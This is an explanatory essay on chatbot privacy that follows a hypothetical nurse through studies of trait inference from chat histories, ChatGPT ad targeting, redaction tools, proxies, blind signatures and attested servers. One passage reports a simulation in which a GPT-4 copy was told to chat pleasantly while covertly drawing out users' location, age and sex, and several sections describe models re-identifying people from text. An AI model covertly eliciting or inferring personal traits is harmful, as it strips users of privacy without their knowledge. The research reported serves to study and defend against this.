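A company can learn what someone is like without learning who she is. If it knows that a user has a chronic illness, works nights and is worried about legal fees, it can choose an advertisement for her, change which products it suggests, or leave her out of an offer, all without knowing her name. It only has to recognise her account when she comes back, which it can do from her login.

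The nurse stated some of these facts herself. A company can get others by *trait inference*, which means guessing attributes such as sex, country or health from text that doesn't state them. For example, if she asks whether lawyers accept payment in instalments, and a week later asks why a bank might refuse someone a credit card, a model could reasonably guess that she is short of money.

### Guessing traits from Reddit comments

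Researchers had long trained special programs to guess an author's age or gender. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) showed that general language models could do this without such training. They asked nine models to guess up to eight traits of each author from 520 Reddit profiles. The best model, GPT-4, was right on its first guess 85.5% of the time, with accuracy ranging from 63% for income to 98% for sex. In one illustration, a commuter complains about getting stuck waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre drivers use in Melbourne, and GPT-4 correctly places the writer there.

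The 85.5% figure measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers about traits that a human could find. Staab and colleagues had no survey of the Reddit users, so they read the profiles themselves, recorded the traits they could work out, and scored the models only on the labels they were fairly sure of. Some users had stated those traits outright, but GPT-4 wasn't only copying out statements. After a commercial tool had removed the places it detected, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%. It also cost about a hundredth as much as the human readers.

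A chatbot can also ask questions that draw out personal details. In a simulation, researchers told one copy of GPT-4 to chat pleasantly while finding out the user's location, age and sex. Other copies played the users and were told not to reveal these facts. The first copy's guesses were right 59% of the time. Real people might be more or less guarded than the simulated users.

### A thousand ChatGPT histories

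Zaman and Garimella ran a test much closer to the nurse's situation. They collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 consenting users: 456 in India, 206 in Nigeria, 205 in Brazil and 190 in Pakistan. They could check guesses against the participants' own reports of their age and country, and the gender on their crowdwork profiles, which are more reliable than another reader's opinion.

The researchers kept only what the users had typed. They used an open model, Llama 3.3, to flag messages in which users described themselves, such as "I am a single mom of two", and discarded those. The same model then read the remaining messages and guessed each user's country, gender and age bracket. It did this 20 times for each trait, starting with the first 5% of the history and adding 5% each time.

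They scored the guesses with F1, the same combination of precision and recall that PromptAnonBench uses to score groups of conversations. A perfect score is 1. Of the users the model labelled female, 76% were women (precision), and it labelled 50% of the women female (recall). That gives an F1 of about 0.6 for women, compared with 0.84 for men. *Weighted F1*, which averages these scores according to the size of each group (360 women and 697 men), was 0.76.

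The table compares the model with two simpler methods. One always gives the most common answer, and the other is a conventional program trained on word counts, style and topics.

| Trait | Most common answer | Conventional program | Model, first 5% of history | Model, full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.51 |

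The first 5% of a user's messages, or 50 out of 1,000, contained most of the information about country and gender. Age took much longer. For users whose age bracket the model eventually settled on correctly, it typically needed 70% of the history.

The result for country is the strongest but also the least alarming. Brazilians often revealed their country by writing in Portuguese, and because the filter targeted self-descriptions, it could leave in questions that mentioned a local currency. A provider can usually tell a user's country from the network address anyway. For gender, the model identified 76% of users correctly, but answering "male" every time would have been correct for 66%. For age, the model was only slightly more accurate than the conventional program.

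For 212 of the Indian participants, the researchers also had Google and YouTube histories. ChatGPT conversations were the best source for guessing education (0.78), age (0.54) and voting preference (0.52). Search histories were better for religion, income and gender. Zaman and Garimella didn't test whether a model can detect an illness the user never mentions, which many people would care about more than any of these traits.

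### When the profile is wrong

The model labelled 165 of the 360 women as men and gave no usable answer for a few others, so it was right about only half of them. It labelled just 56 of the 697 men as women. It put none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket, and it got the country wrong for nearly half of the Pakistani users. When it named a country outside the four in the study, the answer was the United States or the United Kingdom 91% of the time.

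Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations and found four recurring stereotypes. The model associated technical topics with men, technical skill with Westerners, fluent English with Americans, and contemporary interests with young people. A model's explanation doesn't always reflect what produced its answer, but these explanations fit the errors. Reading more of a person's history didn't reliably correct the errors. The model classified 46% of women correctly after reading a quarter of their history and only 50% after reading all of it, while the share of Brazilians whose country it identified correctly fell from 94% to 81%.

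A wrong guess protects the nurse from a stranger who is trying to find her, because he will look for the wrong person. It doesn't protect her from a company that acts on the guess. Suppose a clinic pays to show an offer of free bowel screening to users over 45, and the chatbot company selects them with a model like this one. If the model classified a 52-year-old as younger because she asked about 3D modelling software, she would never see the offer. She also couldn't correct the mistake, because she wouldn't know that anyone had guessed her age.

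Errors can also hide unfair treatment from people looking for it. If a job advertisement goes mostly to men, an auditor who relies on guessed genders will count many of the women who missed it as men and underestimate the gap.

### What ChatGPT's advertisements already use

Choosing advertisements is the clearest documented case of a chatbot company acting on what a user is like. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), OpenAI's advertising system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings and looks for matching ads. A language model also interprets the chat and proposes candidate ads, and none of these steps requires the user's name.

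Advertisers use "context hints" to describe the conversations they want to target. Cox (2026), in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts, Phone Number*, reports that the news site 404 Media bought two ads to test the system. It used a hint to target people discussing privacy or current technology, with ads saying that OpenAI hires people to read chats. A law firm could presumably target parents worried about custody in the same way.

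The nurse's illness has more protection than her custody case. When OpenAI started testing ads in February 2026, it promised in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* to keep them away from "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". It has since let in some health and finance advertisers, and Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes to the rules between March and August. OpenAI now promises in *Ads in ChatGPT* that no ads appear near personal health conversations.

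It may be hard to say where a personal health conversation begins. SE Ranking, a marketing software company, reports in *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* that ads appeared on 28.69% of its healthcare prompts. That doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, since a question about which supplement to buy can be ordinary shopping. But someone with Crohn's disease might ask the same question because of her illness.

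OpenAI's promise also concerns where an ad appears, but past chats and memories can still influence which ads a user sees elsewhere if personalization is on. If the nurse's sister borrowed her tablet to look up a recipe and saw an ad for family lawyers under the answer, the ad could cause trouble even if OpenAI didn't know the nurse's name, because her sister knows whose tablet it is.

OpenAI also guesses users' ages, and it doesn't show ads to accounts it believes belong to people under 18. It bases its guess on the age a user has stated, how old her account is, when and how she uses the account, and the general topics she discusses. A teenager whom the system mistakes for an adult could therefore see ads that OpenAI didn't intend for teenagers.

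Some evidence also suggests that ads reach different groups unequally. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes an audit by Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa, who created 91 simulated accounts based on neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial compositions. They collected 3,602 ads from more than 127,000 conversations. Each additional $1,000 of median household income reduced the odds of an ad by about 2%. At that rate, if an account from a $100,000 neighbourhood got ads in 10% of conversations, an account from a $50,000 neighbourhood would get them in about 23%.

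The audit couldn't determine the cause, which might be the advertisers' choices, OpenAI's system or differences between the simulated conversations. It found no significant effect of race, but the sample was too small to rule one out. Seeing more ads is a minor harm at most. Still, no real person was behind any of these accounts, so the difference can't have depended on knowing who anyone was.

### Whether this is only statistics about groups

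A defender of the fifth premise could say that all of this concerns a group, not the nurse as an individual. A model that associates night shifts and custody questions with women of about 40 would make the same guess about anyone who typed the same words. A magazine for people with bowel disease carries ads aimed at them, and few readers would call that an invasion of privacy.

This seems right when a company chooses an ad based on the current question and then discards its guess about the user, but it is much less convincing when the company stores that guess with the account. A chatbot with a memory can use a guess about someone's illness or finances in a later conversation about something else, whereas the magazine can't change the ads in the next newspaper its reader picks up.

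A decision based on general statistics still affects a particular person. If a company guesses that the nurse will accept expensive credit and therefore shows her only the expensive loan, she pays the extra interest, even though the company knows her only as an account number. She pays it even if the guess is right about most people like her but wrong about her.

So the premise is false as she states it, but how much that matters depends on the decision. Missing a medical screening could harm her far more than seeing an irrelevant shoe advert. She may also find it harder to challenge a guess than a record. The legal scholars Wachter and Mittelstadt, whom Zaman and Garimella cite, argue that data protection law gives people rights over the data a company collects from them but very little protection against what the company infers.

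### Insurance, hiring and prices

Many of the uses people fear are more serious than advertising. Zaman and Garimella warn that companies could use inferred traits to decide who gets credit, jobs or housing, but they measured only the guesses, not how anyone used them. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026), a study of TikTok ads that uses phone price as a proxy for income, raises the concern that poorer shoppers will face higher prices or worse goods if sellers think they are less able to walk away from a deal. Nobody seems to have documented an insurer, employer or lender making such decisions from traits inferred in chatbot conversations. OpenAI says it never gives advertisers users' chats or sensitive information about users.

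To raise the nurse's premium because of her chats, an insurer would also have to connect them with her application, which has her name on it. It would probably do that through her account, in which case her first premise would fail. The fifth premise matters more for offers she never sees. An employer can't reject an application from an unknown user, but it can show its job advertisement to an audience that excludes her.

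Some of this targeting does rely on identifiers. Cox found that advertisers can upload lists of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs, which OpenAI matches to its users. An advertiser needs at least 25,000 matches to show an ad to the people on a list, but it can use a shorter list to exclude people. A recruiter could use an exclusion list to hide a job ad from everyone it has previously turned down. If the nurse were on that list, leaving her name out of her chats wouldn't help, because OpenAI would match her by the email address or phone number on her account.

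She might also click on a law firm's ad and give the firm her name through its contact form. If the firm had aimed the ad at conversations about custody, it could then guess what she had been discussing with ChatGPT.

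## How well people and tools remove identifying details

The nurse can remove other identifying details from her messages besides her name, though this won't change what her account reveals. Researchers have tested how well people remove such details and whether software does it better.

### What people take out

In the mental health interviews by Kwesi and colleagues, most of the ten people who protected their personal details tried to keep their stories from being linked to them. One removed everything she thought could identify her, another was vague about names and timing, and a third asked the chatbot to treat her problems as those of "a 65-year-old woman in a book".

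That disguise may have revealed more than she intended. She was herself a woman aged between 65 and 74, so anyone who guessed that the character was the author would have learned her sex and rough age.

Participants who worried about hackers often withheld identifying details, but those who worried about employers or insurers seldom did anything about it. Kwesi and colleagues think people can easily picture what a thief does with a card number but struggle to picture how anyone could misuse a description of their anxiety, so they withhold the number but describe the anxiety in full.

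These were people's own accounts. The researchers had no chat logs, so they couldn't check how much the ten had removed.

In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026), researchers watched ten computer science students use a copy of ChatGPT for tasks such as searching a lease and drafting emails. The students didn't know the study was about privacy. In the first session, eight of them shared most of the personal information in their materials without any sign of considering it. One left out a few details, and one hardly used the chatbot.

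In the second session, whenever a student tried to send a name, address, date of birth or similar identifier, a panel appeared and offered to remove or change it. Nine students tried to send such details, and eight used the panel to hide at least some.

The researchers designed the panel to ignore other sensitive information, such as health and financial details. Only one student looked for these details and removed them. Four others noticed or suspected such details but left them in. One student copied the text of an insurance document starting just below his name and said, "As long as we just exclude the name, it should be fine."

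A study of ten students working with invented documents can't show how often patients make this mistake, and people may be more careful with their own secrets. But the result suggests that users of any such tool may assume that whatever it doesn't flag is safe.

### Whether feeling in control makes people say more

Kwesi and colleagues suggest that withholding identifiers can embolden people to share things that put them at risk. If they are right, the nurse could end up worse off by leaving out her name.

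*Misplaced Confidences*, by Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, reports three experiments with university students. In the first, 132 students filled in a questionnaire for what they believed was a new campus networking site. They could skip any question. Half were told that the site would definitely publish their profiles, and the rest that it would publish a random half of the profiles. The second group's profiles were half as likely to be published, yet those students answered only 61.5% of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% in the first group.

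The researchers think the gap arose because the random draw took away the students' sense of control. The gap was larger for intrusive questions than for harmless ones, and the second group wrote about as much as the first when asked about their courses. Both results are evidence against another possible explanation, that students made less effort on a profile that might never appear.

A second experiment, with 200 students, varied who could see the site. When publication was uncertain, students answered fewer intrusive questions if teaching staff could also read the answers. Staff access made much less difference when publication was certain.

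In the third, 134 students answered questions about behaviour such as stealing and drug use. For some, answering a question automatically gave permission to publish the answer. Others had to tick a box to allow publication, and they released more answers to the sensitive questions. One group could also allow the researchers to publish their sex, age and country of birth. All of them did, and they were no more guarded about the sensitive questions, although the extra details made them easier to identify.

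This supports the worry about the nurse only indirectly. The students controlled publication, whereas she would control what goes into a private message, and none of the experiments involved a chatbot.

*Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026) reports the closest chatbot experiment. A chatbot interviewed 188 people about using AI in job interviews. One group submitted their transcripts unchanged, another could edit them freely first, and a third edited them with software that flagged identifying details and suggested changes. Both editing groups knew from the start that they could edit.

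If this knowledge had made people less guarded, their transcripts should have contained more identifying details before editing than those of the group that couldn't edit. The published figures don't show this. The group that couldn't edit had 0.247 identifying details per message. The free editors finished with 0.259 after a net increase of 2.6%, so they must have started with about 0.25. The group with software finished with 0.107 after a cut of 41.2%, so it must have started with about 0.18.

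However, the researchers counted identifying details and did not measure how intimate the answers were, and job interviews are a much milder subject than trauma. The worry that people tell a chatbot more because they have left out their names is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it.

In the experiment, only 19% of the free editors' changes reduced the identifying details, while 12% added some. Most of the other changes, such as corrections of typing errors, did not affect privacy.

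### Judging what a text gives away

People find it easier to remove a stated fact than to notice an implied one. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) gave 240 people in the US short invented comments, each of which let a language model infer one trait of the author. Participants rated how likely a model was to infer each of eight traits, including age, location and occupation. They spotted the right trait 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%).

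The researchers then told participants which trait the comment revealed and asked them to rewrite the comment so that a model could no longer infer that trait. Participants succeeded in 28% of cases, while ChatGPT succeeded in 50% when given the same task.

In one comment, the writer mentioned that people respected them more for "driving them around", and a model inferred that the writer was a taxi driver. A participant changed the phrase to giving people rides, which left the clue in place. ChatGPT removed the mention of driving, which prevented the inference. Another comment described the ghost of an executed monarch in the ornate halls of the Residenz, a palace in Munich. ChatGPT called the building "a famous palace" but kept the monarch and the halls, and the model still inferred the city. A participant prevented this by changing the palace to a local ghost story spot and the monarch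 to a man.

In a sample of 124 rewrites, paraphrasing was the most common method and the least successful, working 37% of the time. Deleting the clue worked 63% of the time, and replacing it with something more general worked 67%. These rates are useful only for comparing the methods, because the researchers tried to include equal numbers of successes and failures in the sample.

The nurse knows her own life, so she may recognise clues in her message that a stranger would miss. But nobody will tell her which trait the message reveals before she starts rewriting it.

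### How redaction tools work

The simplest tools, such as Microsoft's Presidio, use *entity detection*. They look for text with a fixed pattern, such as an email address, and use a trained program to find words that refer to people, places, organisations or dates. They then delete each item or replace it with a label such as [PLACE].

*Generalising* means replacing a detail with a broader one, such as replacing a town's name with "a town in the north". This keeps some of the meaning but protects the author only if many people fit the broader description.

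A tool can also replace details with *false substitutes*, such as another town or another illness. The text then reads naturally, so a reader may not notice the change. But the experiments with invented interviews showed that a false detail can point to the wrong person.

The most elaborate method is *rewriting against a simulated attacker*. One language model reads the text and guesses facts about the author, noting the phrases that led to each guess. A second model rewrites those phrases. The two steps repeat until the first model's guesses fail or the tool reaches a set number of rounds.

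*Rescriber* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a browser extension that lets ChatGPT users replace personal details with labels or more general wording before they send a message. For example, it can change "Alex" to [NAME1] or "my colleague". The labels are numbered so that the chatbot can tell people apart, and the extension restores the real names in the reply it displays. In a test with 12 users, the extension helped them remove unnecessary personal details.

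A tool that uses a company's model to remove identifying details from a message has to send that company the original. Rescriber can avoid this by running a small model on the user's own computer.

### What the tools miss

Krčo and colleagues tested redaction tools on text about invented people whose characteristics came from US census data. A language model wrote text for medical appointments, chatbot conversations and meetings that contained one direct identifier, such as a phone number, and five indirect ones, such as occupation and date of birth. After a tool had redacted the text, GPT-4.1 tried to recover the identifiers.

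The researchers counted a person as re-identified if the model recovered the direct identifier. If it didn't, they used Rocher and colleagues' method to estimate the chance of picking the person out of the US population from the details the model had recovered, and counted the person as re-identified if that chance was above one in five. The table gives the share of people re-identified when the text stated the details plainly, when it stated them in an unusual way, and when it only implied the indirect details.

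| Tool | Stated plainly | Stated unusually | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Azure (entity detection) | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| Presidio (entity detection) | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Scrubadub (entity detection) | 37% | 89% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's redaction prompt | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Small Llama model with Rescriber's prompt | 36% | 63% | 25% |
| Simulated attacker, given the full list of traits to hide | 2% | 18% | 18% |
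| Simulated attacker, given five of the 15 traits | 44% | 64% | 22% |

Unusual wording includes slang, odd formatting and partial masking. A user who tries to disguise her phone number by typing it in words, or her surname by putting spaces between the letters, may hide it only from the redaction tool. In text with unusual wording, direct identifiers were the main reason entity detection failed. In plainly worded text, the tools caught most direct identifiers, and the remaining risk came mainly from indirect ones.

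Azure did well partly because it also removed a lot of harmless text. Presidio did much worse in languages other than English. Its failure rate for plainly stated details was 48% in English and 88% in Spanish, though the Spanish set of texts was smaller.

These rates are high partly because Krčo and colleagues chose people with rare combinations of traits. The test is therefore a poor guide to the average user's risk, but a reasonable one for a nurse who is probably the only person in her town with her combination of traits. Another test used text with no direct identifiers, as when a user leaves out her name and contact details. When the text plainly stated nine indirect identifiers, 60% of people were still identifiable after Presidio redacted it.

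The last two rows of the table show that rewriting protects very well against an attacker when the tool has a complete list of details to look for, but much less well when the list is incomplete. A standard list is unlikely to include a detail such as an argument in a medication room.

### Testing the tools against a web search

Wen and Li found that masking names left most of their vulnerable interviews identifiable. They also point out that earlier tests of rewriting used attackers that couldn't search the web. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) reports tests with attackers that could. The researchers took 53 of Anthropic's real interviews in which a model had already found the interviewee or a small group, such as a paper's coauthors. They redacted the interviews in several ways and had three models try to identify the interviewees again.

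AURA, a method for anonymizing interviews, decides what to remove from each interview individually instead of relying on a fixed list of traits. A model with web search first works out which details could lead to the person. AURA then rewrites the text against a simulated attacker to find the risky passages, masks them, and generates several sets of replacements. It picks the version that reveals the least, breaking ties in favor of the one that keeps more useful information.

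| Method | People identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One request to a model, with detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One request to a model, with brief instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Earlier method with a simulated attacker | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Heavy random word replacement | 0 | 0.0% |

The ranges in the middle column cover the three attacking models and, for AURA, three versions of the tool. "Information kept" measures how much a researcher could still learn by connecting facts about the interviewees with what they said about their work.

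Brief instructions protected people better than detailed ones, probably because the detailed ones also told the model what to preserve. Someone who asks a model to anonymize a message while keeping everything important may get back a message that still contains most of the details that identify her.

AURA did best among the methods that left text readable and useful, but it doesn't guarantee protection against a stronger attacker. It is also hard to run privately, because even the versions that rewrite text with open models relied on a separate model with web search to decide what to hide. A tool that hides the author from a stranger may also do little against the provider, since Pham and colleagues found that rewriting barely reduced the linking of unnamed prompts to known accounts.

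### What redaction does to the answer

Redacting a research interview removes some information, but redacting a medical or legal question may also lead to worse advice. Advice about a fever can change if the patient takes a medicine that suppresses the immune system. A legal answer may depend on the date someone received a court document, and custody law differs between US states.

In *LLM-Redactor* (2026), a small language model answered 50 prompts before and after a tool masked the personal details in them, and a judge model rated the answer to the original prompt better 78% of the time. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) found that anonymizing the input reduced performance more for more capable models. Performance collapsed on questions that required finding facts in documents but improved for most models on a test of common misconceptions.

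In *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how removing different types of sensitive information affected Gemini's answers. They took 384 prompts that each contained five sensitive statements, removed one statement at a time, and had a separate model score the answers. When the user wanted a task carried out, removing information about relationships lowered the score by 14.25 points on average, while removing health information raised it by 0.19. When the user wanted a personal response, removing health information lowered the score by 5.78.

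The scores have no natural unit, so they are useful mainly for comparison. They also reflect a model's rating of each answer, not whether a doctor would agree with it. An answer that misses a dangerous drug interaction because the patient left out a medicine could still score well.

On tasks, false health details did about 14 points more damage than omissions. The chatbot treated the invented condition as real and solved the wrong problem. In personal conversations, false details did slightly better than omissions, perhaps because the chatbot could still respond with sympathy to an invented illness. This difference between tasks and personal conversations may partly explain why other studies disagree about substitutes. *Anonymous-by-Construction* (2026) reports that substitutes preserved at least 93% accuracy in answering questions, while *A Case Study on the Impact of Anonymization Along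 the RAG Pipeline* (2026) found that they hurt answers drawn from documents more than plain labels did.

*Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) reports the most encouraging result. In one test on medical exam questions, 873 of 976 personal details were removable, including the patient's age in 109 of 113 cases. But these were multiple-choice questions, so the listed answers could help a model make up for missing facts. The researchers could also try different versions to find which details mattered, whereas a patient has to decide what to leave out before she knows the answer.

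### One message at three strengths

Suppose the nurse lives in Wisconsin, a state of about 6 million people, in a small town called Ashby. She has already left out her own name:

> I'm 41 and a nurse at the hospital in Ashby. I have Crohn's disease. On 3 March a colleague, Mark Dale, assaulted me in the medication room. My custody hearing is on 14 April. Could my illness or the assault count against me?

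She could redact this lightly, moderately or heavily.

| Strength | New message | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Mask names and dates | "I'm 41 and a nurse at the hospital in [PLACE]. I have Crohn's disease. On [DATE] a colleague, [NAME], assaulted me in the medication room. My custody hearing is on [DATE]. Could my illness or the assault count against me?" | The town, the colleague's name and both dates |
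| Generalise | "I'm in my forties and work in healthcare in Wisconsin. I have a long-term illness. A colleague assaulted me at work this year, and I have a custody hearing soon. Could either count against me?" | Also her exact age, profession and diagnosis, and the room |
| Ask a general question | "In Wisconsin, can a judge deciding custody consider a parent's long-term illness, or an assault on that parent at work?" | Also her age range, her line of work, her hearing and any statement that this is about her |

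The masked version looks anonymous, but the chatbot can no longer tell which state's law applies. If it asks and she answers "Wisconsin", about 12 other people in the state share her age, job and illness, on the earlier assumptions. If one in 200 such people has a custody hearing coming up, the expected number of other matches falls to 0.06. A stranger could again be fairly sure that only one person fits, although finding her would be harder without the town.

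The generalised version keeps the state, which the legal answer depends on, and drops details that probably don't affect it. Suppose 8% of residents work in healthcare, a quarter of those are in their forties, a quarter of those have a long-term illness, and one in 200 of those has a hearing soon. About 150 people would fit that description. Mentioning the assault would shrink the group, perhaps to a handful, so she might leave it out if she only wants to know about her illness.

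The general question could come from a law student. It should get a reasonable account of the law, but not advice on how to show that her illness is under control or explain her night shifts. Asking it also wouldn't help much if she had opened the chatbot because she needed to talk about the assault.

The colleague and the other parent would probably recognise the first two versions. If either found even the general question on her tablet, he would have little doubt who had asked it.

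How much detail to remove also depends on the question. "A long-term illness" may be enough for a question about custody but is too vague for one about a flare-up. When asking about the flare-up, she could give her diagnosis, age and medicines and leave out the town, the hearing and the assault. Separating the details this way would help if someone saw only one of the conversations, but not if a leaked file grouped them by account.

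### The case for simple redaction

Removing identifying details takes time and judgement that a frightened person may not have. Five of the people Kwesi and colleagues interviewed took no precautions because they thought nothing would work. They were too pessimistic, since deleting a name is free, needs no software and almost never changes a medical or legal answer.

Taking out names also removes the easiest way to find someone in a leaked file, which is to search for their name. The task is simple enough to do reliably. In Krčo and colleagues' test, when the text contained one plainly stated direct identifier and no indirect ones, GPT-4.1 left it recoverable in only 1% of cases.

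To get this benefit, the nurse has to check everything she pastes or uploads. She should also remove the names of her colleague, her children and the other parent, because anyone who looks them up may find her.

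## Ways to separate the conversation from the account

OpenAI receives the nurse's login and network address with her message, however carefully she edits it. Other measures keep her wording but change the information sent with it, or where a model processes it.

### Temporary chats, deletion and opt-outs

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all have a temporary or incognito mode that keeps a conversation out of the list of past chats, so someone who later picks up the nurse's tablet won't find it there. But the companies still keep the text for periods ranging from up to three days at Google to at least 30 days at Anthropic, according to AI News.

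In Brave's *Your AI Chats Aren't Private (And How "Unlinkable Inference" Can Help)*, Erik Chi calls ChatGPT's incognito mode "completely a scam" because every prompt stays tied to the user's account. Chi helped create a rival service, the Open Anonymity Project. His co-creator, Ken Liu, more mildly calls the mode an interface feature. Liu's description seems fairer, because hiding a chat from family is useful as long as the user doesn't assume it is also hidden from OpenAI.

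When someone deletes an ordinary chat, the company eventually deletes its copy too, except for any copy it has already detached from the account. Once the company's copy is deleted, a court can't get it from the company. But the nurse has a hearing next month, and US courts can penalise people who destroy evidence relevant to their case. She should ask her lawyer before she deletes anything about the illness, the assault or her children.

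Opting out of training keeps a future model from learning her story, unless she gives feedback, which overrides the setting. She loses nothing by opting out, so she has little reason not to. With all of these settings, she has to trust the provider to keep its promises, because she can't inspect its servers.

### No account, or a throwaway one

If the nurse uses a chatbot without logging in, the provider can't put the conversation in the same file as her old job application. The provider still receives her network address and details of her device. A virtual private network (VPN) would replace her address with one belonging to the VPN company, but that company would then know hers.

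A throwaway account with a nameless email address gives similar protection at first, but if she keeps using it, it builds up its own record of her conversations. It may also be hard to open. Pham, Sheffey and colleagues (2024) note in *ProxyGPT* that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude require an email address and phone number to open an account, and propose sending queries through volunteers' browsers instead. More recently, Pham and colleagues write that services commonly require users to register with a real identity to get full functionality. Paying for a better model usually requires a card number too.

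Neither option stops people who know the nurse from recognising her story, and both may only delay investigators.

### How a proxy breaks the link

A *proxy* is a service that passes on requests for other people. Duck.ai, run by the search company DuckDuckGo, is a proxy for several chatbots, and its free version needs no login, as TechRadar's *Duck.ai by DuckDuckGo review* notes. If the nurse uses it to ask Claude a question, three things happen:

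1. Her browser sends the message to DuckDuckGo, which also receives her network address.
2. DuckDuckGo removes the address and other personal metadata, then sends the text to Anthropic as its own request.
3. Anthropic's model writes a reply, which DuckDuckGo passes back to her browser.

Duck.ai sends her question to Anthropic along with those of its other users, with no login for Anthropic to look up. A subpoena to Anthropic for her account would yield nothing from these chats. But Anthropic still has to receive her words as readable text for the model to compute a reply. If she sends the full message about Ashby, Anthropic receives the same paragraph that a stranger would read in a leaked file.

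DuckDuckGo's *Duck.ai Privacy Policy and Terms of Service* goes too far in saying that nobody can tell whether a user or someone else submitted the personal information in a prompt. Few people other than the nurse would write her message in the first person, and Pham and colleagues linked some prompts to known accounts from the text alone.

Contracts govern what happens to the text afterwards. According to DuckDuckGo's *How does Duck.ai protect my privacy?*, all the model companies have agreed not to train on these chats and to delete them immediately after replying, with some exceptions. OpenAI and Anthropic may hold chats in short-term memory for up to an hour, and Anthropic may keep them where the law requires it or to combat malicious use. PrivacyTools' *Duck.ai* calls these guarantees "contractual rather than cryptographic" and advises people with genuinely sensitive material to use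 something else.

The user also has to trust DuckDuckGo. The company says it doesn't store prompts, but it sorts a random sample of messages into about 40 broad topics and keeps the topic with details such as the hour and approximate country. By default, recent chats stay in the browser on the user's device. This arrangement protects her well against a subpoena to DuckDuckGo, but the other parent could still read those chats if he has her unlocked tablet.

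Duck.ai's free models include GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 need a subscription. Subscribers pay through Apple, Google or the payment company Stripe, and DuckDuckGo may hold their email addresses. The payment shows that a subscriber uses the service, but DuckDuckGo doesn't attach her identity to the prompts it forwards. Turning on the optional approximate location setting could undo some of a user's redaction, because DuckDuckGo then tells the model company which city is nearest to her.

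### Tickets that nobody can trace

The Open Anonymity Project tries to offer a similar service without asking users to trust the company in the middle. It calls this *unlinkable inference*, meaning that nobody can connect a request to a person or connect one person's sessions with each other.

It relies on *blind signatures*, which let an issuer sign a ticket without seeing it. The IETF's *Privacy Pass Architecture* (2022), a draft internet standard, describes tokens of this kind, which nobody can link to the moment they were issued. In one common method, the issuer publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. It chooses them so that raising a number to the power e, raising the result to the power d, and keeping only the remainder after dividing by N gives back the original number.

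Suppose N is 33, e is 3 and d is 7. The nurse's browser picks a random ticket number, 5, and a random disguise, 2. It then does the following:

- It sends the issuer 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7.
- The issuer signs the 7 by computing 7⁷, which leaves 28, and sends that back.
- The browser divides out the disguise: 28 ÷ 2 = 14.

Ticket 5 now has a valid signature, 14. Anyone can check it, because 14³ is 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. The issuer saw only 7 and 28, so it can't recognise 5 and 14 when the ticket comes back. Any number it has signed could have been this ticket under some disguise. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

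In The Open Anonymity Project's *oa-chat*, the browser exchanges a ticket for a temporary access key, uses that key for one session and gets a new one for the next. The chat history stays in the browser. Liu says the project's own systems don't see prompts or replies, whereas a proxy that does see them becomes another place where everyone's conversations are collected. A key with no name attached doesn't hide the network address a request comes from, so the connection also needs a relay or VPN.

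The project acknowledges that the model company can still read the prompts. Liu distinguishes two kinds of prompt. A question about where to get antidepressants in Palo Alto is sensitive mainly if the company knows who asked it. An anonymous key solves that problem. But if someone uploads a CV and then starts an hour of therapy, the text itself identifies them, even with an anonymous key.

Separate sessions also make the chatbot less convenient. It keeps no memory of earlier sessions, so the nurse has to explain the illness, the assault and the custody case again each time. If she pastes in the same paragraph, the repeated text links her sessions, and no signature scheme can prevent that. She benefits from separate keys only if she also divides her questions between sessions.

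### Computers that prove what they run

A *trusted execution environment* is a sealed part of a computer, designed so that the machine's owner can't see inside. The model still processes the nurse's message, but the company running the model doesn't see it. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Google's Private AI Compute and WhatsApp's Incognito Chat use this approach.

Meta announced Incognito Chat in May 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026), the company can't read these conversations and doesn't save them, and the messages disappear by default.

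A user can't see inside a data centre to check this, so her phone asks the computer for proof, a process called *attestation*. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical paper that the company last updated in October 2026, explains how it works:

1. AMD, which makes the processors, builds a different secret into each one. The processor uses it to make a signing key, and AMD certifies that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
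2. When the sealed machine starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of its software. Changing the software changes the fingerprint.
3. The phone sends a random number. The machine creates a new encryption key, and the processor signs a report that ties together the fingerprint, the key and the random number.
4. The phone checks the signature, makes sure the random number is the one it just sent, and checks that the fingerprint appears in a log kept by another company, Cloudflare.
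5. If every check succeeds, the phone encrypts the message so that only that machine can read it.

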